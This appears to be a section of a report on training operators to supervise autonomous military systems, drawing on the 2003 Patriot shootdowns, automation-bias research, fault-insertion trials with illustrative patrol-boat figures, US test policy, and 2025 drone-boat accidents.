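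Experience can also lead operators to dismiss a genuine warning sign. Suppose the boat pauses before its turns on 80 per cent of missions with the fault, but also on 5 per cent of healthy missions because its processor is busy. An operator would then see pauses on about ten missions a year. A pause would raise the probability of the fault from 0.2 to 3.1 per cent. But the operator would typically wait three years to see a pause on a mission with the fault, and by then would have seen about thirty harmless ones.

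Twenty such operators together supervise 4,000 missions a year, and the fault occurs on about eight. The navy therefore has the experience it needs, but someone has to collect it from operators who may each remember only one occurrence.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the operators of US Patriot air-defence batteries had to pick out a few enemy missiles among many friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that time, more than 4,000 for each engagement. The batteries engaged every missile that threatened an area they were defending, and none of those missiles did any damage. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

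A Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when a Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the software's criteria for such a missile were very broad because programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq, and the descending aircraft met them. The crew had about a minute to decide. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired.

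Some signs pointed the other way, and the inquiries explain why they did not help.

| Sign | What it suggested | Why it did not help |
|---|---|---|
| The track followed the published speed and height for a return to the airfield | An aircraft coming home | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew lacked the wider air picture. |
| The flight path was about to change | The software would probably have reclassified the track if the crew had waited | The Army trained crews to react quickly and engage early. |
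| No reply to the query | An enemy, or a friendly aircraft with a fault | The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without warning its crew, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler backup query. |
| Almost everything in the sky was friendly | A false alarm was much more likely than usual | Training had concentrated on generic threats, not on false alarms or on Iraq. |

The missing reply was weaker evidence of an enemy missile than it seemed. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted query system had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. There were 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so if only 1 in 100 friendly aircraft failed to reply (an illustrative figure), there would be 40 silent friendly flights per missile. This ratio is not the probability that the crew was wrong, because the track's speed and descent also suggested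 a missile. But it does show that crews needed to know how the query system usually failed in order to interpret a missing reply.

The official accounts placed little blame on the crew. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. FlightGlobal reported that the crew was watching up to 50 tracks and had successfully engaged a real missile the day before. It described the crew as newly trained, while the Ministry of Defence described them as fully trained. Both may be right, since a crew can complete a course that doesn't cover a problem they soon face.

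The F/A-18 was lost after the order to bring launchers to "ready". Accounts of the original error differ. According to Central Command, as reported in an article in the AI Incident Database, a battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, writes that radar interference created a false missile track, and that the interceptor homed in on the jet because there was no missile to hit. If Hawley is right, the error would have been harder to spot from the aircraft's behaviour, because the track the operators were watching was not an aircraft's.

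Some people did know about the false tracks. In another article in the AI Incident Database, a reporter named Riggs recalls being in a Patriot command post during the war when a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst in and shouted at the crew not to shoot.

### What Hawley concluded

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the 1970s. In 2004 his laboratory investigated the shootdowns at the request of Major General Michael Vane, who wanted to know how to make operators vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom".

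*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had already shown the software misclassifying tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem. The cases in the test reports could have taught operators the signs of a false classification, but nobody included the problem in their training. Instead, crews learned to trust the system without question. They practised what the Army's own inquiry called "rote drills", and passed if they carried out the routine correctly. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

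Hawley argues that people are very poor at watching an automated system for long periods and then stepping in, and that such a system is fully automatic in practice if its crew is inadequately trained. After 35 years with Patriot, he was no longer sure what training would be adequate. He still wanted crews to work through hard cases over time so that they would learn when to trust the system and when to look more closely. The Defense Science Board also wanted training scenarios to include "unbriefed surprises".

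Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in a 1992 paper, so he had a stake in this explanation, and much of the evidence behind it remains classified. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board separately criticised the training and the automatic style of operation. It is less certain that better training would have saved the Tornado, because the crew would still have had one minute to decide, no transponder signal and a poor radio connection. A crew that waited until it was sure what every track was might also have let one of the nine missiles through.

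The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army had not made the training much longer and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events did not follow the script. Trainees had apparently learned about the specific surprises of 2003 better than they had learned to handle new ones.

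### The nurses who could not explain themselves

The best-known evidence that trainers can draw out unspoken cues comes from medicine. Kahneman and Klein recount a study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) of nurses in newborn intensive care. Some of these nurses could detect a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, but they could not explain how when the researchers asked.

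The researchers then asked the nurses about specific babies, using a type of interview that McDermott and colleagues later adapted for autonomous systems. The nurses' accounts revealed a range of cues and patterns, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who relied on general training could have drawn the opposite conclusion from them. Crandall and a colleague confirmed the findings with nurses from another hospital and turned them into a course for newcomers to the job.

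This is good evidence that people can know more than they can readily explain, and that patient questioning can draw out some of that knowledge. Kahneman and Klein report that the course spread widely, but they give no figures on whether nurses who took it detected more infections. Klein's own firm published the course manual, which is another reason to want such figures.

The nurses could also learn the early signs more easily than a boat operator can, because infections are common among babies in intensive care and a blood test soon shows whether a nurse was right. An interviewer can recover a cue only if somebody has learned it, and most operators would have had no case of the steering fault in the example to learn from.

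### Practising on failures

When faults are rare, trainers can cause them on purpose. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this with 24 people running a simulated process-control system, with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. During training, the aid gave some wrong advice to one group but not the other. The researchers then recorded how much of the relevant data each participant looked at before accepting a diagnosis.

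Participants who had experienced failures in training checked significantly more than those who had not. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, those who followed it tended to be the ones who had checked least, although checking too little did not always lead to a mistake. The experiment was small, and checking a diagnosis that has just appeared on a screen is easier than noticing an odd turn in the ninth hour of a watch.

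What operators learn also depends on the kind of failure they see in training. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016), in *Experience of automation failures in training*, trained 45 people for three and a half hours, each with one of three versions of an automatic repair system. One version was always right, one misdiagnosed faults, and one failed to detect them. A week later, everyone faced both kinds of failure. People who had trained with missed faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. They had learned that the system could miss a fault, but apparently not that it could misdiagnose one. Differences in trust between the groups disappeared during the test.

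Other researchers have tried to teach people where an AI system errs. Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, used software to find groups of cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and described each group in plain words. Participants learned these descriptions before starting work. The training improved accuracy by about 5 per cent on a task of spotting traffic lights in blurred street images, but brought no clear benefit on a question-answering task. The weaknesses participants learned were those of particular AI models that are now outdated.

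A more recent medical trial suggests that general instruction is not enough. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Half received correct advice from a language model. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored about 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the first group. The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not make the doctors immune. The course covered AI in general and gave them no practice with the errors they would meet in the trial. The earlier experiments suggest that such practice is needed.

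### A training procedure for the patrol boats

The following procedure puts these findings together for the steering fault. Its figures are illustrative.

1. Collect cases. Trainers gather every recorded run with a confirmed fault from the whole fleet, with the maintenance report that confirmed it. They add near misses, faults from acceptance tests, and incidents that operators describe in interviews. For faults that have not happened yet, they can use Klein's "premortem". The team imagines that a mission has already ended in disaster, and each member takes two minutes to write down why.

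2. Contrast normal runs with failing ones. Trainees watch pairs of turns by the same type of boat in the same wind with the same load, so that they learn to recognise the fault instead of the weather. The set also needs odd but harmless runs, such as a boat avoiding a drifting container. Without these, trainees may learn to object to anything unusual.

3. Practise with immediate feedback. The recording stops before the outcome is clear, and the trainee has to judge whether something is wrong and what to do. The rest of the recording then shows what happened. Sixty two-minute clips, half of them with a fault, take two hours. They show the trainee as many faults as 75 years of ordinary supervision would.

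4. Test on unseen faults. Trainers hold back some recordings of the steering fault and at least one whole type of fault. A trainee who does well on new steering faults but misses the withheld type has learned a cue, and still needs practice in recognising that something unfamiliar is wrong.

5. Refresh after software changes. Trainers rerun the old cases on the new version in a simulator and check whether the pause still comes before the failure. If it does not, they tell operators to stop relying on it and start collecting again.

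Simulated faults show only the signs that programmers put in. If they gave the boat a stuck rudder but left out the pause that signals it, trainees could practise all week without learning that cue. Recordings of real failures should make up as much of the training set as possible, preferably ones in which nobody intervened before the outcome was clear.

Practising with so many faults may also make operators expect them. Someone who has just seen 30 failures in two hours will probably be too suspicious on the first quiet watch, and not suspicious enough after weeks without a fault. Trainers should tell operators how rare the fault is and repeat a short practice session every month or so. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making With the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop trainer for less experienced Patriot crew members, and a similar tool would make these sessions cheap.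 Trials should measure operators before and after the training to test whether it works.

### When a cue should become an alert

The pause is a cue that engineers could measure as the time between the boat's command to turn and the first movement of the rudder. Software can time it continuously on all eight boats.

Kahneman and Klein list the conditions that must be met before a formula can replace a judgement. For the pause, engineers would need to know which quantities matter, including the sea state and the load on the processor. They would also need a reliable record of which boats had the fault, and enough similar cases to set a threshold. The benefit would have to justify the work, and conditions would have to be unlikely to change so much that the formula became obsolete. The navy could meet most of these requirements after a year or two of collecting cases. The last is the most doubtful,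 because any steering update might change the pause.

If these conditions are met, the software will probably do better than the operator. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared expert judgement with formulas. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and the experts in 8. The other 65 showed no difference. Much of the formulas' advantage came from consistency, since people often judge the same case differently on different days.

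Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality tests and built a statistical model of how each clinician used the scores. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Engineers could try this by asking experienced operators to rate several hundred recorded turns and fitting a model to the ratings. The model would reflect any mistaken belief the operators shared, so engineers would still have to check it against confirmed faults.

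With the earlier figures, about 3 per cent of missions flagged for a pause would involve a real fault. That is just above the cost rule's limit of 2 per cent, so it would justify a quiet notice but not a loud alarm. The operator, rather than the software, should watch for a cue if nobody can measure it, if there are only a few cases, or if its meaning depends on information the software lacks, such as a fishing festival that fills the bay with small boats.

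When software takes over watching for a cue, operators may lose some of the skill that discovered it. There is medical evidence for this from Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after clinics introduced AI that points out possible growths. The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, and differences between patients may explain part of the fall. The result is still a reason to keep teaching operators to notice the pause after the alert is installed, since they will need that skill if the alert fails.

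### Long watches, reliable machines and new versions

A person who knows a cue perfectly can still miss it. Norman Mackworth showed in the 1940s that people watching a clock hand for occasional double jumps began to miss more of them within about half an hour. The patrol-boat operator's watch lasts ten hours. Training does little to prevent this, and Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect anyone to sustain vigilance over an automated system. Shortening watches and giving operators other useful work in quiet periods are more promising.

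Reliable machines make failures harder for operators to catch. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people fly a simulated aircraft while automation monitored the engines. Participants caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low reliability. When monitoring the engines was their only task, they did well in both conditions. An operator with eight boats, a radio and a log to keep is closer to the participants who did badly. Kahneman and Klein use the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to become more passive and less vigilant when algorithms are in charge, and warn that it makes supervising an algorithm difficult.

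One response is to insert simulated faults into real watches, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. Operators then see faults often enough and get immediate feedback. But on a military console, an operator may dismiss a real fault as an exercise. The console would have to reveal each simulated fault as soon as the operator responds, and insert none while a boat is near the ferry or the boundary.

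Learned signs also go out of date. Ten sailors died in 2017 when the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker near the Strait of Malacca. *Machine Failing* (2024) reports that the Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. The Navy's review criticised designers for adding automation without considering people skilled on older equipment. Just after an update, an experienced operator may be at more risk than a novice. For example, a veteran may have learned that a pause before a turn signals a fault. If new steering software removes the pause but leaves the fault, a prompt turn will reassure the veteran but not a novice who never learned the sign.

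### Failures that nobody foresaw

Training operators is still worthwhile because they sometimes catch failures that no designer anticipated. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and ground radar had not confirmed any of the five. The satellite system had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. No rule in the system covered this error, so detecting it depended on an operator who knew what an attack should look like.

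Unlike an alert, a person with a good sense of what is normal can object to something that nobody has described. But Petrov knew that his system was new and had reasons to doubt it, while the Patriot crews had learned to trust theirs. He later admitted he had not been certain. Successes like his become famous, whereas an operator's failure to notice something strange rarely becomes known unless people die. Nobody can say how often trained operators catch unforeseen failures, but Hawley's account of Patriot tests going wrong when events did not follow the script suggests they do so less often than one would hope.

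So training for unfamiliar faults is worth its modest cost, but a designer should not count on it when deciding whether a system is safe enough to use. It will also achieve little if operators have to justify a hunch before acting on it, because the nurses could not have justified theirs. The patrol-boat operator should be free to slow a boat down or ask it for a camera picture simply because something looks wrong. At ten pauses a year, asking for a picture every time would take only a few minutes. A hunch is a poor reason to fire a weapon, however, because the operator cannot know whether it comes from skill.

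## Testing the aids before and after fielding

Engineers can test a forecast, a baseline or an alert by replaying recorded patrols, but a replay can't show whether an operator in the ninth hour of a watch will notice the alert, believe it and turn the boat in time. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of an AI-enabled system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. A trial therefore has to test the operator, the boats and the aid together.

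### A trial with inserted faults

Suppose 16 operators each stand four ten-hour watches in a simulator with the real console. Each operator has one watch with no aid, one with a forecast, one with a history display and one with an alert. The order varies between operators so that practice doesn't favour one aid. Testers insert between zero and eight faults into each watch, four on average, which gives 64 faults per condition. These figures, like the others about the patrol boats, are illustrative.

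The faults in the trial should cover all six ways a boat goes off course, from sticking steering gear to false navigation signals. Testers also add harmless oddities and a few cases where the aid is wrong, because otherwise operators could score well by doing whatever it suggests.

The main measure is whether the operator intervened before the last safe moment. Testers can find that moment by rerunning each fault and sending the correct order later each time, until it no longer prevents the harm. They should also record how many seconds were left when the operator intervened, because a success with two seconds to spare is a narrow one.

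Needless interventions also matter, because an operator who stopped every boat at the start of the watch would never intervene too late. Testers can measure workload with a questionnaire and a second task, such as answering calls from the coastguard. If operators with the alert turn more boats in time but miss twice as many calls, the alert has a drawback that the main measure does not capture.

Testers should separate results by type of fault. A forecast might help a lot with boundary faults and not at all with a dead camera, and an average would hide the difference. Once testers know what each aid contributes, they should repeat the trial with the combination the navy intends to field, because aids that help separately can compete for operators' attention when used together.

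A test with four faults in ten hours has about five times the fault rate assumed earlier for the fleet, so about half of the alerts at the cost rule's threshold would be real, compared with 16 per cent in service. Testers should therefore report false alarms per hour and calculate alert precision from the base rate in service. Frequent faults also keep operators vigilant, so some test watches should have no fault, or just one near the end.

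### Fifty-nine faults without a miss

If an alert misses 5 per cent of faults, the chance that it catches n faults in a row is 0.95ⁿ. That chance is 5.1 per cent for 58 faults and 4.8 per cent for 59. An alert with a miss rate of 5 per cent or more would therefore get through 59 faults without a miss less than one time in 20. This is what it means to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the miss rate is below 5 per cent. For any other miss rate m, the number of faults is:

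n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m), rounded up

| Claim, with 95 per cent confidence | Faults needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 |
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 |
| Miss rate below 0.1% | 2,995 |

An alert that misses only 1 per cent of faults still has a 45 per cent chance of failing this test by missing at least one of the 59 faults. Testers can allow for this by planning a longer trial, with 93 faults if they accept one miss or 124 if they accept two. They have to choose the number beforehand, because adding faults until the result looks good would make the confidence figure meaningless.

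The same arithmetic applies to late interventions, but only if the results are independent. An operator who is slow once is likely to be slow again, so 64 faults spread over 16 operators may provide only as much information as about 40 independent ones. If the operators intervened in time on all 64, the test would then support a claim that the late-intervention rate is below about 7 per cent, rather than 5. If the 64 faults were of six types, each type would have about 11 faults, and 11 timely interventions would show only that the late-intervention rate for that type is below 24 per cent.

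Comparing two aids takes more data than checking one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase in timely interventions from 80 to 95 per cent of faults, testers would need about 75 independent faults with each aid. To detect an increase from 90 to 95 per cent, they would need about 435 with each.

These numbers cover only the faults that testers thought to insert. Suppose the testers' list includes 80 per cent of the faults that occur at sea, and the alert misses 5 per cent of those but half of the rest. Its true miss rate would be 14 per cent, but the trial would show a rate of about 5 per cent.

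William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, writes in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that testers must have a complete list of the factors that can make an AI system perform wrongly, and must test for all of them. He also wants them to check that the system reliably alerts the operator when it is not working as designed. Checking the alerts is reasonable, but nobody can know that the list is complete, especially when an enemy is looking for new ways to make the system fail. A separate team can at least test the alerts with faults their designers have not seen.

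Service records give a rough estimate of how much the list leaves out. If 40 faults have occurred at sea and six were of kinds seen only once, the chance that the next fault will be of a new kind is about 6 in 40, or 15 per cent. This estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, assumes that faults keep arising in the same way, so it doesn't account for new enemy tactics.

### What US testing policy asks

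The most relevant US rules are in the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems that took effect on 9 December 2024. The manual also applies to systems other than weapons, so it would cover unarmed patrol boats that Directive 3000.09 excludes.

The manual requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including outside the conditions it was designed for. Testers must also evaluate how well users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent unintended outcomes. The trial described above closely resembles what these two requirements call for. The manual also requires test data that developers have never seen, a plan for monitoring the system in service, and criteria for when to test it again. Test organisations must support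 safeguards such as automated alerts and a return to an earlier software version.

The manual sets no pass mark and no minimum number of faults. It measures "workload" by how much work the system can handle, although elsewhere it calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature.

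The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives separate guidance on testing during development. The department followed it in September 2025 with a guidebook on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025).

The larger change since 2024 has been to the office that oversees operational testing and issued the manual. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office on the grounds that redundant and non-essential functions were slowing the delivery of weapons (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Posts for naval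 warfare fell from 15 to 6, then rose to 8. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) cites the same audit for a fall from 126 to 30, and it is unclear why the starting figures differ.

The armed services run the tests, so trials can continue, but with fewer people checking them. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173. As of February 2026, according to the letter, it included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a faster route to fielding. GAO concluded that the cuts raise the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that GAO did not confirm any such case.

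Such cases have also become harder for outsiders to find. On 30 July 2026, the office restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of US vulnerabilities. That is a real risk, but the reports were also one of the public's main sources of information on whether weapons work.

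### Two accidents with drone boats

The US Navy had two accidents in trials of autonomous boats in the summer of 2025. The fullest account is Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters investigation. In July, a boat stalled off California during a test meant to showcase the Pentagon's best drone boats. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another drone boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side and vaulted over its deck. Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had each built one of the boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identifies the stalled boat as Saronic's from its appearance.

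A few weeks earlier, on 23 June, a support boat was towing another BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, but he was rescued and declined medical attention. The Maritime Executive reports that someone had sent "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on".

An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. The Navy and both builders declined to comment. The Pentagon has since paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats.

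In July, the operators knew that one boat had stalled, because they were working on it. The reports do not describe their displays or establish whether anyone could see that the second boat was heading for the first, so any judgement about which aid might have helped is inference.

An alert for any boat on course to pass close to a stationary one seems the most promising aid, since the people who knew about the stall were probably concentrating on the repair. A forecast might also have helped, but only if it showed the stalled boat staying where it was. One based on planned routes could have shown both boats moving safely apart. If the second boat was travelling at, say, 15 metres a second, and its operators needed 110 seconds, as the patrol-boat operator did, they would have had to see the danger from 1,650 metres away. If the boat turned towards the stalled one when it was closer than that,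 only collision avoidance on board could have prevented the crash.

None of the four aids seems likely to have helped during the tow. The command was a mistake that a forecast could not have shown, and an alert after the engine started would probably have come too late. Software that blocks the engine from starting while a boat is under tow might have prevented the accident.

It is better for accidents to happen in trials than in service, and the Pentagon described its tests as "competitive and iterative". But these accidents are useful only if testers turn them into test cases. Testers should add a boat stalled in another boat's path and an accidental engine command to the faults they insert next time.

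### Watching the aids in service

A trial covers a few hundred hours, which a fleet in service soon exceeds. For each alert, the console should log the reading that set it off, the threshold, the software version, what the operator did and when, and what turned out to be wrong. It should also log every override, meaning any time an operator dismisses an alert, reverses an automatic action or intervenes without an alert. Interventions without an alert are especially useful because in some of them the operator caught a problem that the alerts missed.

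The alert log can mislead because it doesn't include the anomalies that the alert missed. At the threshold from the cost rule, the patrol boats should produce about 47 true alerts a month. If the number falls to 25, either the boats are having fewer anomalies or the alert is missing more of them. To find out which, someone has to check a random sample of hours in which no alert sounded, using radar tracks and maintenance records.

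Near misses reveal problems before an accident does. If operators used to turn boats away with a minute to spare and now typically have 15 seconds left, something has changed, even though every boat turned in time. Reviewers should look at all the cases with little time left and ask what used up the time.

Engineers should revise thresholds and baselines on a schedule rather than after each embarrassing miss, because a single miss is weak evidence of the miss rate. They should check a new threshold on patrols they did not use to choose it, and keep the old value on file so they can reverse the change.

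An update to the boats' software also restarts the count of 59, because the earlier result was for a different system. With monthly updates, a full trial of each would take 708 faults a year. A more practical approach is to rerun all recorded faults automatically on each version, and bring operators back whenever an update changes how the boats move or what the console shows. The replay has to simulate the boats' new responses, because an old recording shows only how the old software responded.

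It is unclear whether the Pentagon will do this kind of monitoring. Three of the ten officials GAO surveyed, who worked on ten military AI projects, did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The ten projects were a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. But the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

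### Can repeated accidents be reduced?

Kwik (2025) argues in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Asser Institute, The Hague) that armies can't prevent every first accident with AI but can make repeats much rarer. He proposes treating legal approval of a weapon as provisional and revising it as field evidence comes in. Units would track harm to civilians, share reports with each other and with headquarters, and restrict a system as soon as a pattern appears.

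In his main hypothetical example, autonomous drones kill several civilians during a one-month operation because a local clothing pattern, seen from a certain angle, makes the software misclassify them. Each platoon sees only one error and treats it as a freak accident.

Many rules call for a new review when a system or its surroundings change. Directive 3000.09, for instance, requires one for a variant of an approved weapon if its algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially. In Kwik's example, the drones have had the flaw all along, but people learn of it only later. A rule that applies only when the system changes would not require a new review, so he is right that new knowledge should be enough to reopen an approval.

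Kwik offers no data to show that repeats would fall, but a simple calculation shows when they could. Suppose ten platoons each fly 20 missions in the month and one mission in 50 causes such an accident. About four accidents would be expected in total, but each platoon would have only a 6 per cent chance of two or more. If every platoon reports to the others and all stop flying after the second report, the average number of accidents prevented depends on how complete and how fast the reporting is.

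| Share of accidents reported | All flights stop at once | All flights stop a week later |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.1 of 4 | 1.2 of 4 |
| Half | 1.1 of 4 | 0.6 of 4 |

Sharing reports could therefore halve the deaths or make little difference. Kwik acknowledges that reporting is the weak point. He cites research finding that US reviews after strikes are often slow and incomplete, and focus on whether the attack achieved its military aim. He suggests that systems log all their inputs and outputs. This would help with machines that return, but a drone that explodes on its target without a radio link leaves no log.

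The response also has to be broad enough to prevent errors whose exact cause is unknown. In the example, field reports would show that the errors involved local civilians, but not that a textile pattern caused them. Kwik argues that a commander should act on the broader explanation, for instance by grounding the drones or using them only where no local civilians are present. That protects people but can deprive the unit of a weapon it may need, and a commander under attack may not accept this.

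The Patriot shootdowns are an older, real-world test of the idea. The Army responded both times, yet a second loss followed the first, and similar mistakes persisted in later tests. Kwik's claim is plausible for a fault that recurs in the same form, if people notice and report it quickly. It is much weaker for faults that keep changing, including those an enemy causes on purpose.

### Systems that keep learning in use

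Most military AI stays fixed between updates. A system with online learning continues to adjust itself in service as it processes new data. This may help it keep up with an enemy who changes tactics, but it also makes nearly everything an operator uses to predict its behaviour less reliable.

Suppose boat five learns from each patrol and adjusts its steering overnight. Its certification applies to the boat as testers measured it, before these changes. The forecast still uses a model of how the boat used to turn, and the baseline describes how often it used to correct its course. The pause that operators learned to notice before a steering fault may disappear or start to occur in normal operation. The certification, the forecast, the baseline and the operators' warning sign all depend on the boat behaving as it did before, so they can go wrong together, and none is a reliable check on the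 others.

Data collection may not keep up with the changes to a boat. A reasonable baseline takes about 50 hours of data from several patrols, but a boat that changes every night provides ten hours for each version, all from one night. If the eight boats learn separately, they also gradually become eight different systems. The operator can then no longer judge one boat by comparing it with the rest, and testers learn less about the others from a trial of one.

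The danger depends on how much the system changes. Kwik thinks the worry that learning immediately invalidates a legal review is often overstated, because adjusting individual values in a neural network does not necessarily change its behaviour fundamentally. But small changes can add up, and an adversary can try to steer them. Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, warns in Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that camouflage, deception and electronic warfare could distort the data such a weapon learns from.

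The strictest proposals Kwik describes would freeze the software at deployment or prohibit online learning afterwards. Another would require new testing after any change to the system's operating state, which amounts to a ban for a boat that learns every night. Areej would allow adaptive systems within clear limits on where and when they operate, with continuous monitoring and a reliable way to deactivate or reassess them. This leaves open how to monitor a system for abnormal behaviour while its normal behaviour is changing.

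For the patrol boats, a good compromise would be to collect data at sea and train new versions of their software ashore. Engineers would test each version and install it on all eight boats on the same day, with a new forecast model and a note to operators about what has changed. The boats would adapt in weeks instead of overnight, which could matter in a war, but operators would at least know which version the forecast and the baseline describe.

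### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer can use the following list to judge whether a developer has done this testing. Each item requires a finished record, such as a log or a trial report, because a plan shows only what the developer intends to do.

1. Needs. Interviews with at least three operators in each role, checked against incident logs, link every aid to a decision that operators find hard.
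2. Time. The developer has timed trained operators late in a watch, and the forecast stays accurate enough for longer than their slow responses take.
3. Baselines. Each one states its conditions, software version, hours and number of patrols, and a fixed copy exists to reveal gradual change.
4. Alerts. Each has a written assumption, signal, rule, deadline and authority, plus a default action that is safe for that particular problem.
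5. Thresholds. The developer reports false alarms per day and alert precision at the real base rate, and a named commander has decided how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.
6. Training. Operators have practised on recorded failures and taken a test that included a type of fault they had not seen.
7. Trial. Operators used the real console on full-length watches, with and without each aid, and the report gives late interventions, needless interventions and workload.
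8. Numbers. The claimed miss rate is no lower than the number of independent faults can support, and results appear separately for each type of fault.
9. Surprises. A team that did not design the aids chose some of the faults, and the report lists known faults that nobody tested.
10. Service. A named person reviews alerts, overrides, near misses and a sample of quiet hours, and has the authority to restrict the system at once.
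11. Versions. The software now on the boats is the version that passed the tests, and it does not change itself between updates.
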